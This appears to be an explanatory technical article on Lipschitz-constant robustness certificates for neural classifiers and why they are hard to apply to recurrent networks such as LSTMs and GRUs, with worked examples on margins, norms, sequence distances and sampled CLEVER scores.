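# Lipschitz assumptions in neural network robustness certificates, and where they fail for recurrent networks

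## Robustness certificates, margins and recurrent networks

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input below a stated size will alter a classifier's decision on that input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that many trained networks change their predicted class under perturbations too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker. Testing can't rule this out, because a network that withstands every known attack may still fail under a new one. A certificate covers every perturbation below its stated size, including untested ones.

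Many certificates take the winning class's lead over its rivals and divide it by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that lead can shrink as the input moves. The result is a distance within which the decision can't change. Most work on this method concerns feed-forward networks, which pass an input once through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network applies the same step to each piece of a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, so an early disturbance goes through that step repeatedly. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, trace the difficulty of certifying such networks to approximation errors that pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate.

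The argument can fail because no finite Lipschitz constant exists, or because the constant grows with the length of the sequence until the guaranteed distance is too small to matter. It can also fail when a suitable constant exists but the value used in the formula is unproven, or proven but far too large.

### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, its scores. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Let $c$ be the predicted class for some original input $x_0$. For each rival class $j$, the margin function is

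$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

Here $c$ stays fixed while $x$ varies. If the scores at $x_0$ are 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, the network predicts the first class, with margins of 1.4 and 2.4 over the other two. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin stays above zero.

To say how far an input has moved, one needs a norm, which is a way of assigning a single length to a vector of changes $\delta$. Three are standard:

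- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

The choice of norm affects which changes a certificate covers. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.01 each is a change of size 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 0.1 in $\ell_2$ and 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$. A certificate for changes up to size 0.05 therefore covers it only if size is measured in $\ell_\infty$.

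In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as a perturbed input $x_0 + \delta$ whose predicted class differs from that of $x_0$. The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest $\delta$ that produces one. It varies by input, so a network can be robust on one image and not on another. The definition also doesn't depend on the correct label, so if the network misclassifies $x_0$, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

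### Why attacks and certificates bound the distortion from opposite sides

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, which is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If the attack finds an example at distance 1.3, the minimum distortion is at most 1.3. A certificate gives a lower bound, so a proof that rules out adversarial examples up to distance 0.2 shows that the minimum distortion is at least 0.2.

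*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) reports both a certified lower bound and an attack-based upper bound for recurrent networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Its method encloses the outputs between linear functions and needs no Lipschitz constant, but the logic of the two bounds is the same. One of the networks receives each image in four pieces. Averaged over the test inputs, the certificate reaches an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.2321 per piece, while the attack succeeds at 1.3321. The average minimum distortion lies between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of nearly six. A better attack or a better proof could narrow the range.

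A failed attack or certification is much less informative than a successful one. An attack that finds no adversarial example at distance 0.5 may have missed one, and a method that can't certify 0.5 may be using crude estimates on a network that is robust at that distance. Relatedly, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Heavy training can make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny margins.

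For feed-forward networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$, deciding exactly whether a given perturbation size is safe is NP-complete. Every known method for finding the exact minimum adversarial perturbation can therefore take time that grows very quickly with the size of the network, so in practice people compute lower bounds on that minimum instead.

### Lipschitz constants

Take a function of one variable and draw a straight line through any two points of its graph. The steepness of that line is the change in output divided by the change in input. If no such line is steeper than some number $L$, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the function:

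$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function, so is any larger number. The best constant is the smallest one, which for a function that is differentiable everywhere is the least upper bound on the absolute slope.

A Lipschitz function need not have a derivative everywhere. The absolute value $|x|$ has a kink at 0, where it has no derivative. But the line through any two points on its graph has a slope between $-1$ and $1$, so $|x|$ is Lipschitz with $L = 1$. The ReLU function also has a kink at 0 and is Lipschitz with the same constant.

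Whether $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant depends on the domain. The line through the points at $a$ and $b$ has slope $a + b$. Between −5 and 5 this slope never exceeds 10 in absolute value, so 10 is a Lipschitz constant on that interval. On the whole line the slope is unbounded, so no finite constant exists. This is why local Lipschitz constants are useful, since they have to hold only inside a given ball around one input. The function $x^2$ is also the simplest case of one signal multiplying another, which gated recurrent networks do at every step.

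A step function, equal to 0 left of zero and 1 from zero onward, is worse than either. The steepness between two points on opposite sides of the jump is 10 if they are 0.1 apart and 1,000 if they are 0.001 apart. Restricting the function to a smaller interval around zero doesn't help, because the interval still contains the jump.

The predicted class jumps from one label to another when the input crosses a decision boundary, so Brau and colleagues note that no classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it always predicts the same class. The Lipschitz condition applies to the scores, or to the margin functions built from them, because these change continuously.

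For inputs with many coordinates, a norm replaces the absolute value on the input side: $|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$. The constant $L$ depends on the norm, so it is useful for a certificate only if the norm is stated. For example, the smallest Lipschitz constant of a function that adds up 100 pixel values is 1 with respect to the $\ell_1$ norm, 10 with respect to $\ell_2$ and 100 with respect to $\ell_\infty$.

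### The vanilla recurrent network

A recurrent network receives one frame $x_t$ at each time step $t$ and keeps a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, as its memory of the frames so far. In the plainest version, usually called a vanilla RNN, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

The weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offset vector $b$ are fixed after training and are the same at every step. A final linear layer turns a hidden state into outputs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, distinguish networks that produce an output at every step from networks that produce only one, often after the last frame. A classifier of whole sequences produces a single output, the vector of scores $V h_T + d$ after $T$ frames.

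The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope, $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, is at most 1, which it reaches at $x = 0$. Gated networks also use the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$. A product of two numbers that sum to 1 is largest when both are one half, so this slope is at most 1/4. These bounds are Lipschitz constants for the two functions. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) uses the same bounds in explaining why gradients explode or vanish over many steps.

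### Gated networks: LSTM and GRU

The vanilla RNN overwrites its whole state at every step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of factors between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, an operation written $\odot$. In the form that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, analyse, and that the software library PyTorch implements, the equations are

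$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of the old cell state survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ goes in. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. (From here on $f_t$ with a time index is the forget gate, while $f_j$ and $f_c$ remain class scores.)

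The first LSTMs had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting $f_t = 1$, so the cell state accumulated as a sum. Later work added the gate so that the network could reset its memory. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were its most critical components. Leaving out the forget gate would make the mathematics easier, but it would remove one of those components.

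Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) stress the additive form of the cell update in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. Because the network adds new content to old instead of replacing it, a feature from an early frame can persist for many steps when the forget gate is near 1. A perturbation of that frame can persist in the same way.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, does without a separate cell state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it as a simpler relative of the LSTM. With offsets added, their equations are

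$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate $z_t$ sets the mix of old state and candidate, so each entry of the new state lies between its old value and the candidate's value. A GRU state whose entries start between −1 and 1 stays in that range.

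Published versions of these networks differ in ways that are easy to miss. Chung and colleagues attach $z_t$ to the candidate and $1 - z_t$ to the old state, so an update gate near 1 replaces the old state in their version but keeps it under the convention above. PyTorch follows Cho and colleagues in how it uses $z_t$, but applies the reset gate after the multiplication by $U_h$ instead of before it. Some LSTMs also have peephole connections, which feed the cell state into the gates. Swapping $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ is only a change of notation, but moving the reset gate or adding peepholes changes the function, so a Lipschitz constant proved for one version must be proved again for the other.

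### Unrolling

A recurrent network that has run for a fixed number of steps is the same function as a feed-forward network with one layer per step. Rewriting it that way is called unrolling. For a vanilla RNN and three frames, the steps are

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \tanh(W x_1 + U h_0 + b) \\
h_2 &= \tanh(W x_2 + U h_1 + b) \\
h_3 &= \tanh(W x_3 + U h_2 + b)
\end{aligned}
$$

and the scores are $V h_3 + d$. Substituting each line into the next removes the loop and leaves an ordinary function of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and the starting state $h_0$.

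This network is unusual in that all its layers share the same weights and a new input enters at every layer. Ko and colleagues point out that earlier verification methods assumed all input entered at the first layer. A change to $x_3$ reaches the scores after one tanh and no multiplication by $U$, while a change to $x_1$ goes through $U$ twice and tanh three times. With a hundred frames, a change to $x_1$ would go through $U$ ninety-nine times, so a Lipschitz constant can depend on the length of the sequence. Unrolling gives a different function for each length, and each function has its own smallest Lipschitz constant.

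The unrolled view also defines the input. Hamelbeck and Schiffer stack all the frames and the starting state into one long vector and measure perturbations of that vector. They include the starting state because controllers often restart their models, and an error in $h_0$ then never has time to fade. Ko and colleagues instead give each frame its own ball, so all the frames can move by up to the stated distance at once. The two conventions produce different numbers for the same perturbation. If four frames each move by 0.2321 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the stacked vector moves by twice that, 0.4642.

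A certificate can also cover changes to a single frame while the others stay fixed, which makes sense for text. For the question "What is the name of Roy Roger's dog?", Ko and colleagues certify an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.27 for the word "name" and 0.67 for "dog". These distances are between the vectors that represent words in the network, so the guarantee covers replacing one word with another only if their vectors are within that distance.

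## How a Lipschitz constant turns a margin into a certified radius

Suppose that $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin function $g_j$. Moving the input from $x_0$ to $x_0 + \delta$ then changes the margin by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$, and in the worst case the whole change is a loss:

$$g_j(x_0 + \delta) \ge g_j(x_0) - L_j\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < g_j(x_0)/L_j$, so within that distance class $j$ can't catch up with the predicted class $c$. The prediction holds as long as no rival catches up, which makes the certified radius the smallest of these ratios:

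$$r = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

Weng and colleagues picture the argument in one dimension as a double cone. Two lines with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$ pass through the point $(x_0, g_j(x_0))$, and the graph of the margin has to stay between them. The falling line reaches zero at a distance of $g_j(x_0)/L_j$ from $x_0$, so the margin can't reach zero any closer than that, though it may do so farther away or never.

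The runner-up doesn't always determine the radius. With the earlier scores of 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, the margins are 1.4 and 2.4. If the Lipschitz constants of the two margin functions are 2 and 6, the ratios are 0.7 and 0.4, so the lowest-scoring class determines the radius, which is 0.4. If only one wrong class matters, the ratio for that class can serve as the radius, and it is never smaller than the minimum over all classes.

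Published versions differ slightly in whether they cover perturbations of size exactly $r$. Weng and colleagues include them, while *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires the perturbation to be strictly smaller. The strict version is safe because it excludes the case where the margin is zero and the classes tie, which can happen at exactly $r$.

### A positive margin, and a constant for the right function

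The predicted class has the highest score, so its margins are never negative, though a tie gives a margin and radius of zero. If a program computes the margin from the correct class and the network has predicted another one, the formula returns a negative radius, which certifies nothing.

A large margin does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and its Lipschitz constant by 10, which leaves the radius and the classifier's decisions unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around one small photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz constant for it is at least 10.2/0.07, or roughly 146.

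The constant must also be a Lipschitz constant of the margin function. Many sources give one for the whole score vector, but the difference between two scores can change faster than the vector does. If $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = -x$, a unit change in $x$ moves the score vector by $\sqrt{2}$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and the margin by 2. When $L$ is a constant for the score vector, with inputs and scores both measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, Brau and colleagues divide the margin by $2^{1/q}L$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The extra factor $2^{1/q}$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$, 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$. Omitting it in the $\ell_2$ case makes every radius 41 percent too large.

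Bounding each score separately can make the certified radius much smaller than necessary. Let $f_1(x) = 10x$ and $f_2(x) = 9x$. Adding the two Lipschitz constants gives 19, but the margin is just $x$, with a constant of 1, because the scores rise and fall together. Certificates therefore do better with a constant for the difference itself, which Weng and colleagues call the cross-Lipschitz constant.

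### From gradients to a constant

For a differentiable margin function, the usual route to a constant goes through the gradient $\nabla g$, the vector of slopes along the input coordinates. Hölder's inequality limits the effect of a small step $\delta$ to $\|\nabla g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where again $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. On a suitable region $S$, the largest dual norm of the gradient is a Lipschitz constant:

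$$L = \max_{x \in S} \|\nabla g(x)\|_q.$$

Mixing up the norms produces false certificates. Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere. The gradient's $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are 7, 5 and 4. Dividing the margin by these norms gives certified radii of about 0.29 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, 0.4 for $\ell_2$ and 0.5 for $\ell_1$. A program that divides by the $\ell_2$ norm but labels the result an $\ell_\infty$ radius would report 0.4, even though lowering both coordinates by 0.3 reduces the margin by 2.1, making it negative. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten-digit image, the same mistake can inflate a radius by a factor of up to 28.

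The maximum has to cover the whole region, because the slope at $x_0$ can be much smaller than the slope elsewhere. For example, let $g(x) = \tanh(10x) + 0.5$ and $x_0 = 0.5$. The margin there is almost exactly 1.5, but tanh is so flat that the slope is only about 0.0018. Dividing the margin by this slope gives a radius of 826, although the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.55. The steepest slope anywhere is 10, which gives a valid but conservative radius of 0.15. Recurrent networks contain many tanh and sigmoid units that can saturate in this way. Taking the largest gradient norm from a sample of points covers more of the region, but it can still miss the steep part.

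The region also has to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The change in the margin is the integral of its slope along the line from $x_0$ to $x_0 + \delta$, so the bound on the slope must hold along the whole line. For example, a function could equal 0 for inputs up to −0.001 and 1 for inputs from 0.001 upward, and be undefined in between. Its slope is zero everywhere in its domain, but it changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 500.

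Balls in the usual norms are convex, and so is the part of a ball where all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Trouble starts when someone takes the maximum over realistic inputs only. The vectors that stand for actual words are isolated points, for example, and a gradient bound at those points leaves out everything between them. (A certificate for $x_0$ uses only lines that start at $x_0$, so strictly speaking the region need only contain those.)

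ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, so Weng and colleagues use the one-sided directional derivative instead. This is the slope of the function as one leaves a point in a given direction, and it exists even at a kink. Along any straight line, a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so one can add up the changes piece by piece, with the largest one-sided slope in any direction of unit length replacing the gradient norm. This wouldn't work for a function that jumps, because no slope accounts for the change at the jump.

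### Why a local constant stops at the edge of its ball

A certificate based on a local Lipschitz constant can't reach beyond the ball on which that constant holds. If the ball has radius $R$, the certified radius is

$$r = \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R \right\}.$$

Suppose there is one rival class, the margin is 2, and $L = 4$ holds on a ball of radius $R = 0.3$. The ratio of the margin to $L$ is 0.5, but the certified radius is only 0.3 because the Lipschitz bound doesn't apply outside the ball. At the edge of the ball, the margin is at least $2 - 4 \times 0.3 = 0.8$. If the slope beyond the edge were 100, the margin could fall to zero within another 0.008, so these assumptions don't rule out an adversarial example at distance 0.308.

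A larger ball raises the cap on the certified radius, but the Lipschitz constant must then cover more inputs, so it stays the same or increases. The constants below are invented to show this trade-off for a margin of 2.

| Radius $R$ of the ball | Constant on the ball | Margin divided by constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

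The best ball here lies between the second and third rows, at the size where the ratio equals $R$.

A global constant holds on the whole input space, so the certified radius needs no cap. But the constant must be large enough to cover the network's steepest point, even if no one would ever feed the network that input. Local constants are usually smaller but harder to compute. Luo and colleagues report that mixed-integer programming can find the exact local constant on a ball for ReLU networks, though only for small ones.

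### Layer products, and networks built to have a small constant

Lipschitz constants have been used to explain adversarial examples since the first deep learning work on them in 2013, when Szegedy and co-workers treated a network as a chain of operators and multiplied the constants of its layers. The product is a valid constant for the whole chain. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. For a linear layer and the $\ell_2$ norm, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector.

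The products of the layers' Lipschitz constants were large, which was consistent with the observed fragility. Weng and colleagues note that these products are often very loose bounds. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the true constant is 1 because the layers stretch different coordinates.

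In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko switched to local Lipschitz constants of score differences. They derived an explicit bound for networks with one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their theorem requires the scores to be continuously differentiable, meaning that the gradient exists and varies without jumps. A year later, Weng and colleagues observed that this requirement implies the Lipschitz condition. They assumed the condition directly, which gave them the short proof above and also covered ReLU networks. Their robustness score isn't a certificate, however, because it estimates the constant by sampling.

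The methods above find the constant of a network that has already been trained. More recent work fixes the constant first and trains the network within that limit. Brau and colleagues, who survey ten years of such designs, describe the most common choice, which is to give every layer a constant of 1 so that the product is also 1. ReLU already meets this condition, and a linear layer meets it if its matrix doesn't lengthen any vector. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths.

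Some designers enforce this with a penalty in the training loss that pulls the matrices towards orthogonality, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constant isn't strictly guaranteed. Others train unconstrained parameters and pass them through a formula that always produces an allowed matrix, or change the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

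Certifying an input then takes one forward pass. The certified radius is the difference between the two highest scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. On the photograph where a perturbation of size at most 0.07 erased the ResNet-56's margin of 10.2, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't produce large certified radii unless the margins are also large enough. A network with constant 1 and ordinary training can give radii that are correct but close to zero, so training for these networks also uses losses that penalise any margin below $\sqrt{2}$ times the target radius.

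This method doesn't work for some architectures. Brau and colleagues explain that the attention layers in transformers have no finite global Lipschitz constant because they multiply one function of the input by another. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Distances between sequences

Choosing a norm is enough to define a small change to an image, but for a sequence we must also specify how a perturbation may be spread over the frames. This is another assumption on which the certificate depends.

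Let $L_t$ bound how fast the margin changes when only frame $t$ moves. It has to hold wherever the other frames are within their own permitted balls, since they may be moving as well. Now shift the frames one at a time. Each shift costs at most $L_t\|\delta_t\|$, where $\delta_t$ is the change to frame $t$, so the total loss of margin is at most

$$L_1\|\delta_1\| + L_2\|\delta_2\| + \dots + L_T\|\delta_T\|.$$

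The prediction is safe as long as this sum stays below the margin. Suppose three frames have constants 1, 2 and 5, the margin is 2, and the constants hold on balls large enough not to limit the result.

- If every frame may move by $\varepsilon$, the constants add up to 8 and the radius is $2/8 = 0.25$ per frame.
- If the joint $\ell_2$ length of all the changes is limited, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $2/\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + 5^2}$, or about 0.37.
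- If only the third frame may move, the radius is $2/5 = 0.4$. For the first frame alone it would be 2.

These numbers describe sets of different shapes, and neither of the first two sets contains the other. The joint certificate covers a 0.37 move in the third frame, which the per-frame certificate doesn't. But the per-frame certificate covers moves of 0.25 in all three frames at once, which have a joint length of $0.25\sqrt{3}$, about 0.43. Ko and colleagues use this conversion to state the overall distortion that their per-frame bounds allow. The result is the length of the longest perturbation covered, not a joint radius. If the third frame alone moved by 0.43, the loss could reach 2.17, which is more than the margin.

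The sum also handles unequal budgets. If a sensor's noise level is known to be 0.1 in the first two frames and 0.3 in the third, the margin shrinks by at most $0.1 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.8$, so the prediction stands. A single per-frame radius could not certify this case, because the noise in the third frame exceeds 0.25.

Ko and colleagues adapt the sampled score of Weng and colleagues to recurrent networks. They too divide the margin by the sum of the per-frame constants, and they cap the result at the radius of the frames' balls. When they apply their own certificates to single frames of handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, later points tend to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones. They attribute this to the data, which store each point as a displacement from the previous one, so moving an early point shifts the rest of the drawing. A frame's influence therefore depends on what the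 data encode as well as on how many steps separate it from the output.

### Insertions, deletions and the starting state

None of these distances can handle an added or missing word. Sequences of different lengths are vectors with different numbers of coordinates, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Padding the shorter one with blanks makes subtraction possible but gives a poor measure of the change. If we add a blank to the end of "bat" and compare it with "boat" position by position, three of the four positions differ, although the only change is one inserted letter.

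The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one into the other, so "bat" and "boat" are at distance 1. The margin argument applies to this distance too, because it does not require a distance that comes from a norm. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much the margin can change per character edit. This bound is the Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius is the margin divided by it, rounded down to a whole number of edits. For example, a margin of 2.7 with a constant of 1 certifies two edits.

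The layers inside the network output vectors instead of characters, so they need a different distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use one called ERP, which is also the smallest total over all ways of matching two sequences. Each matched pair adds the norm of its difference to the total, and each unmatched vector adds its own norm. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant with respect to ERP, and the constants multiply as before. For the first layer, which turns characters into vectors, the constant is the larger of the greatest norm of any character vector, which covers insertions and deletions, and the greatest distance between two character vectors, which covers replacements. The final constant doesn't depend on the length of the sentence.

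The certificate was tested on a network that sorts news articles by topic. The best network classifies 74.8 percent of the articles correctly. An exhaustive check of every text within one edit, up to 85,686 per article, shows that 62.07 percent are both classified correctly and robust to any single edit. The Lipschitz certificate proves this for 38.8 percent, but takes about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. At two edits, the exhaustive check is infeasible. The certificate proves robustness for 13.93 percent, and 46.47 percent are still classified correctly under an attack, so the true figure lies between the two.

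Forcing the constant down lowers accuracy. On a dataset of film reviews, ordinary training gave 87.2 percent accuracy and a constant of 129, and the certificate covered no reviews. With the constant held at 1, accuracy fell to 66.6 percent and the certificate covered 7.2 percent of reviews.

The theorem applies to convolutional classifiers, in which each output of a layer depends on a short window of its input, so an edit disturbs only a few windows. A recurrent network has no such window. If someone inserts a word after frame $k$, the network processes the same remaining words from a different hidden state, and the difference carries into every later step. Certifying an insertion therefore requires a bound on how strongly the rest of the run depends on its starting state, and per-frame constants for a fixed length don't provide one.

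The scores also depend on the initial hidden state $h_0$ and, in an LSTM, on the initial cell state $c_0$. A certificate for the frames holds these vectors fixed, and they appear as constant terms in the bounds of Ko and colleagues. This is reasonable if the network always starts from zeros, but not if the state is left over from earlier data, which may themselves have been perturbed.

A certificate can allow for error in the starting state by treating that state as one more input with its own constant. In the example with constants 1, 2 and 5, suppose the starting state has a constant of 4 and is off by up to 0.1. That error can use up 0.4 of the margin, leaving 1.6. Dividing this by 8, the sum of the three frame constants, gives a radius of 0.2 per frame instead of 0.25. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's single stacked vector is more convenient, but a change of 0.1 in a hidden state may be a very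 different disturbance from a change of 0.1 in a sensor reading.

### Three ways the constant can fail

The radius formula uses one number to describe the network, and that number can let a certificate down in three ways.

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. On an unbounded region, even a smooth function can lack one, as $x^2$ does on the whole line. On a bounded region, the cause must be more severe, such as a jump or a slope that grows without limit. Luo and colleagues give the example of layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. Its slope grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero.

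A finite constant exists for each sequence length, but it grows with the length. If it were $1.1^T$ for $T$ frames, a margin of 2 would certify a radius of 0.77 at ten frames and about 0.00015 at a hundred. The certificates would all be true, but those for long sequences would be useless. People usually compute upper bounds on the constant, and a bound may grow only because it is a crude estimate. For self-attention on a ball, Luo and colleagues list an upper bound that grows roughly with the square of the sequence length, along with a tighter one that grows more slowly. Showing that the constant itself grows requires finding inputs where the slope is that steep.

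A suitable Lipschitz constant may exist, but the number in use is unproven or far too large. Overestimating the constant is safe but makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, while underestimating it gives a false certificate. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the standard iterative way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant. They also describe flaws in a published certifier that allowed a model to be reported as robust on 98.42 percent of test digits at distance 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

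The first failure is the easiest to rule out for the recurrent networks defined earlier. The LSTM and the GRU consist of sigmoids, tanh functions, sums and products, which are all continuously differentiable. An unrolled network of any fixed length is therefore continuously differentiable too, and the norm of its gradient is a continuous function of the input. Since a closed ball is closed and bounded, this norm reaches a maximum on it. The ball is also convex, so that maximum is a Lipschitz constant for the network on the ball.

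Both conditions on the set matter. The steepness of $1/x$ is finite at every point of the interval $0 < x \le 1$ but has no largest value there, because the interval excludes zero. The argument must also be repeated for every sequence length. It proves that a largest value exists but gives no way to find it and no limit on its size. The function $\tanh(1{,}000{,}000\,x)$ meets every condition in the previous paragraph. Its smallest global Lipschitz constant is a million, so with that constant even a margin close to 1 certifies a radius of only about one millionth.

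## Why a gradient norm found by sampling is not a bound

One can search for the largest gradient norm in a ball by computing the gradient at many random points and keeping the largest norm. Each evaluation takes little compute with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients.

A gradient norm found by sampling is at most the true local Lipschitz constant, so it gives a lower bound, but a certificate requires an upper bound. Suppose the true constant is 8, the largest sampled norm is 5, and the margin is 2. Dividing the margin by the sampled norm gives a radius of 0.4, while dividing it by the true constant gives 0.25. The larger radius may still be safe, because the margin may not shrink at its steepest rate over the whole distance, but the sampled norm doesn't prove that it is.

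Lower bounds on the constant are still useful for checking claims, since a single sampled norm above a claimed constant shows that the constant is too small. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compare their proved constants for recurrent networks with a sampling baseline. Luo and colleagues check the constants they had already proved for common activation functions by searching numerically for the steepest slope. Their value of 1/4 for the sigmoid replaces a published value of 1, which was valid but four times larger than necessary.

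### From samples to a CLEVER score

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, is the sampled score of Weng and colleagues. It uses statistics to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the sampled ones. For an input $x_0$ and one rival class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$.
2. Compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each point and record the largest.
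3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
5. Take the upper endpoint $\hat a$ of the fitted distribution as the local Lipschitz constant.
6. Report $\min\{g(x_0)/\hat a,\; R\}$ as the score.

These are the batch numbers from their experiments, where $R$ was 5. One batch took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet, a small image classifier, and 8.9 seconds on the larger Inception-v3. At that rate, 500 batches take about 24 minutes on MobileNet and 74 minutes on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

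The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$ as

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

and as 1 for $y \ge a$. The parameters $b$ and $c$ set the width and shape of the curve, and $a$ is the value that no maximum can exceed. If the observed maxima crowd together and stop abruptly at 7.9, the fit puts $a$ close to 7.9. If they thin out gradually, it puts $a$ higher.

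### What the fit assumes

The choice of curve rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the maximum of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as $n$ grows to a limit that is not concentrated at a single value, that limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull distribution. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull because the gradient norm is bounded and this family has a finite upper endpoint.

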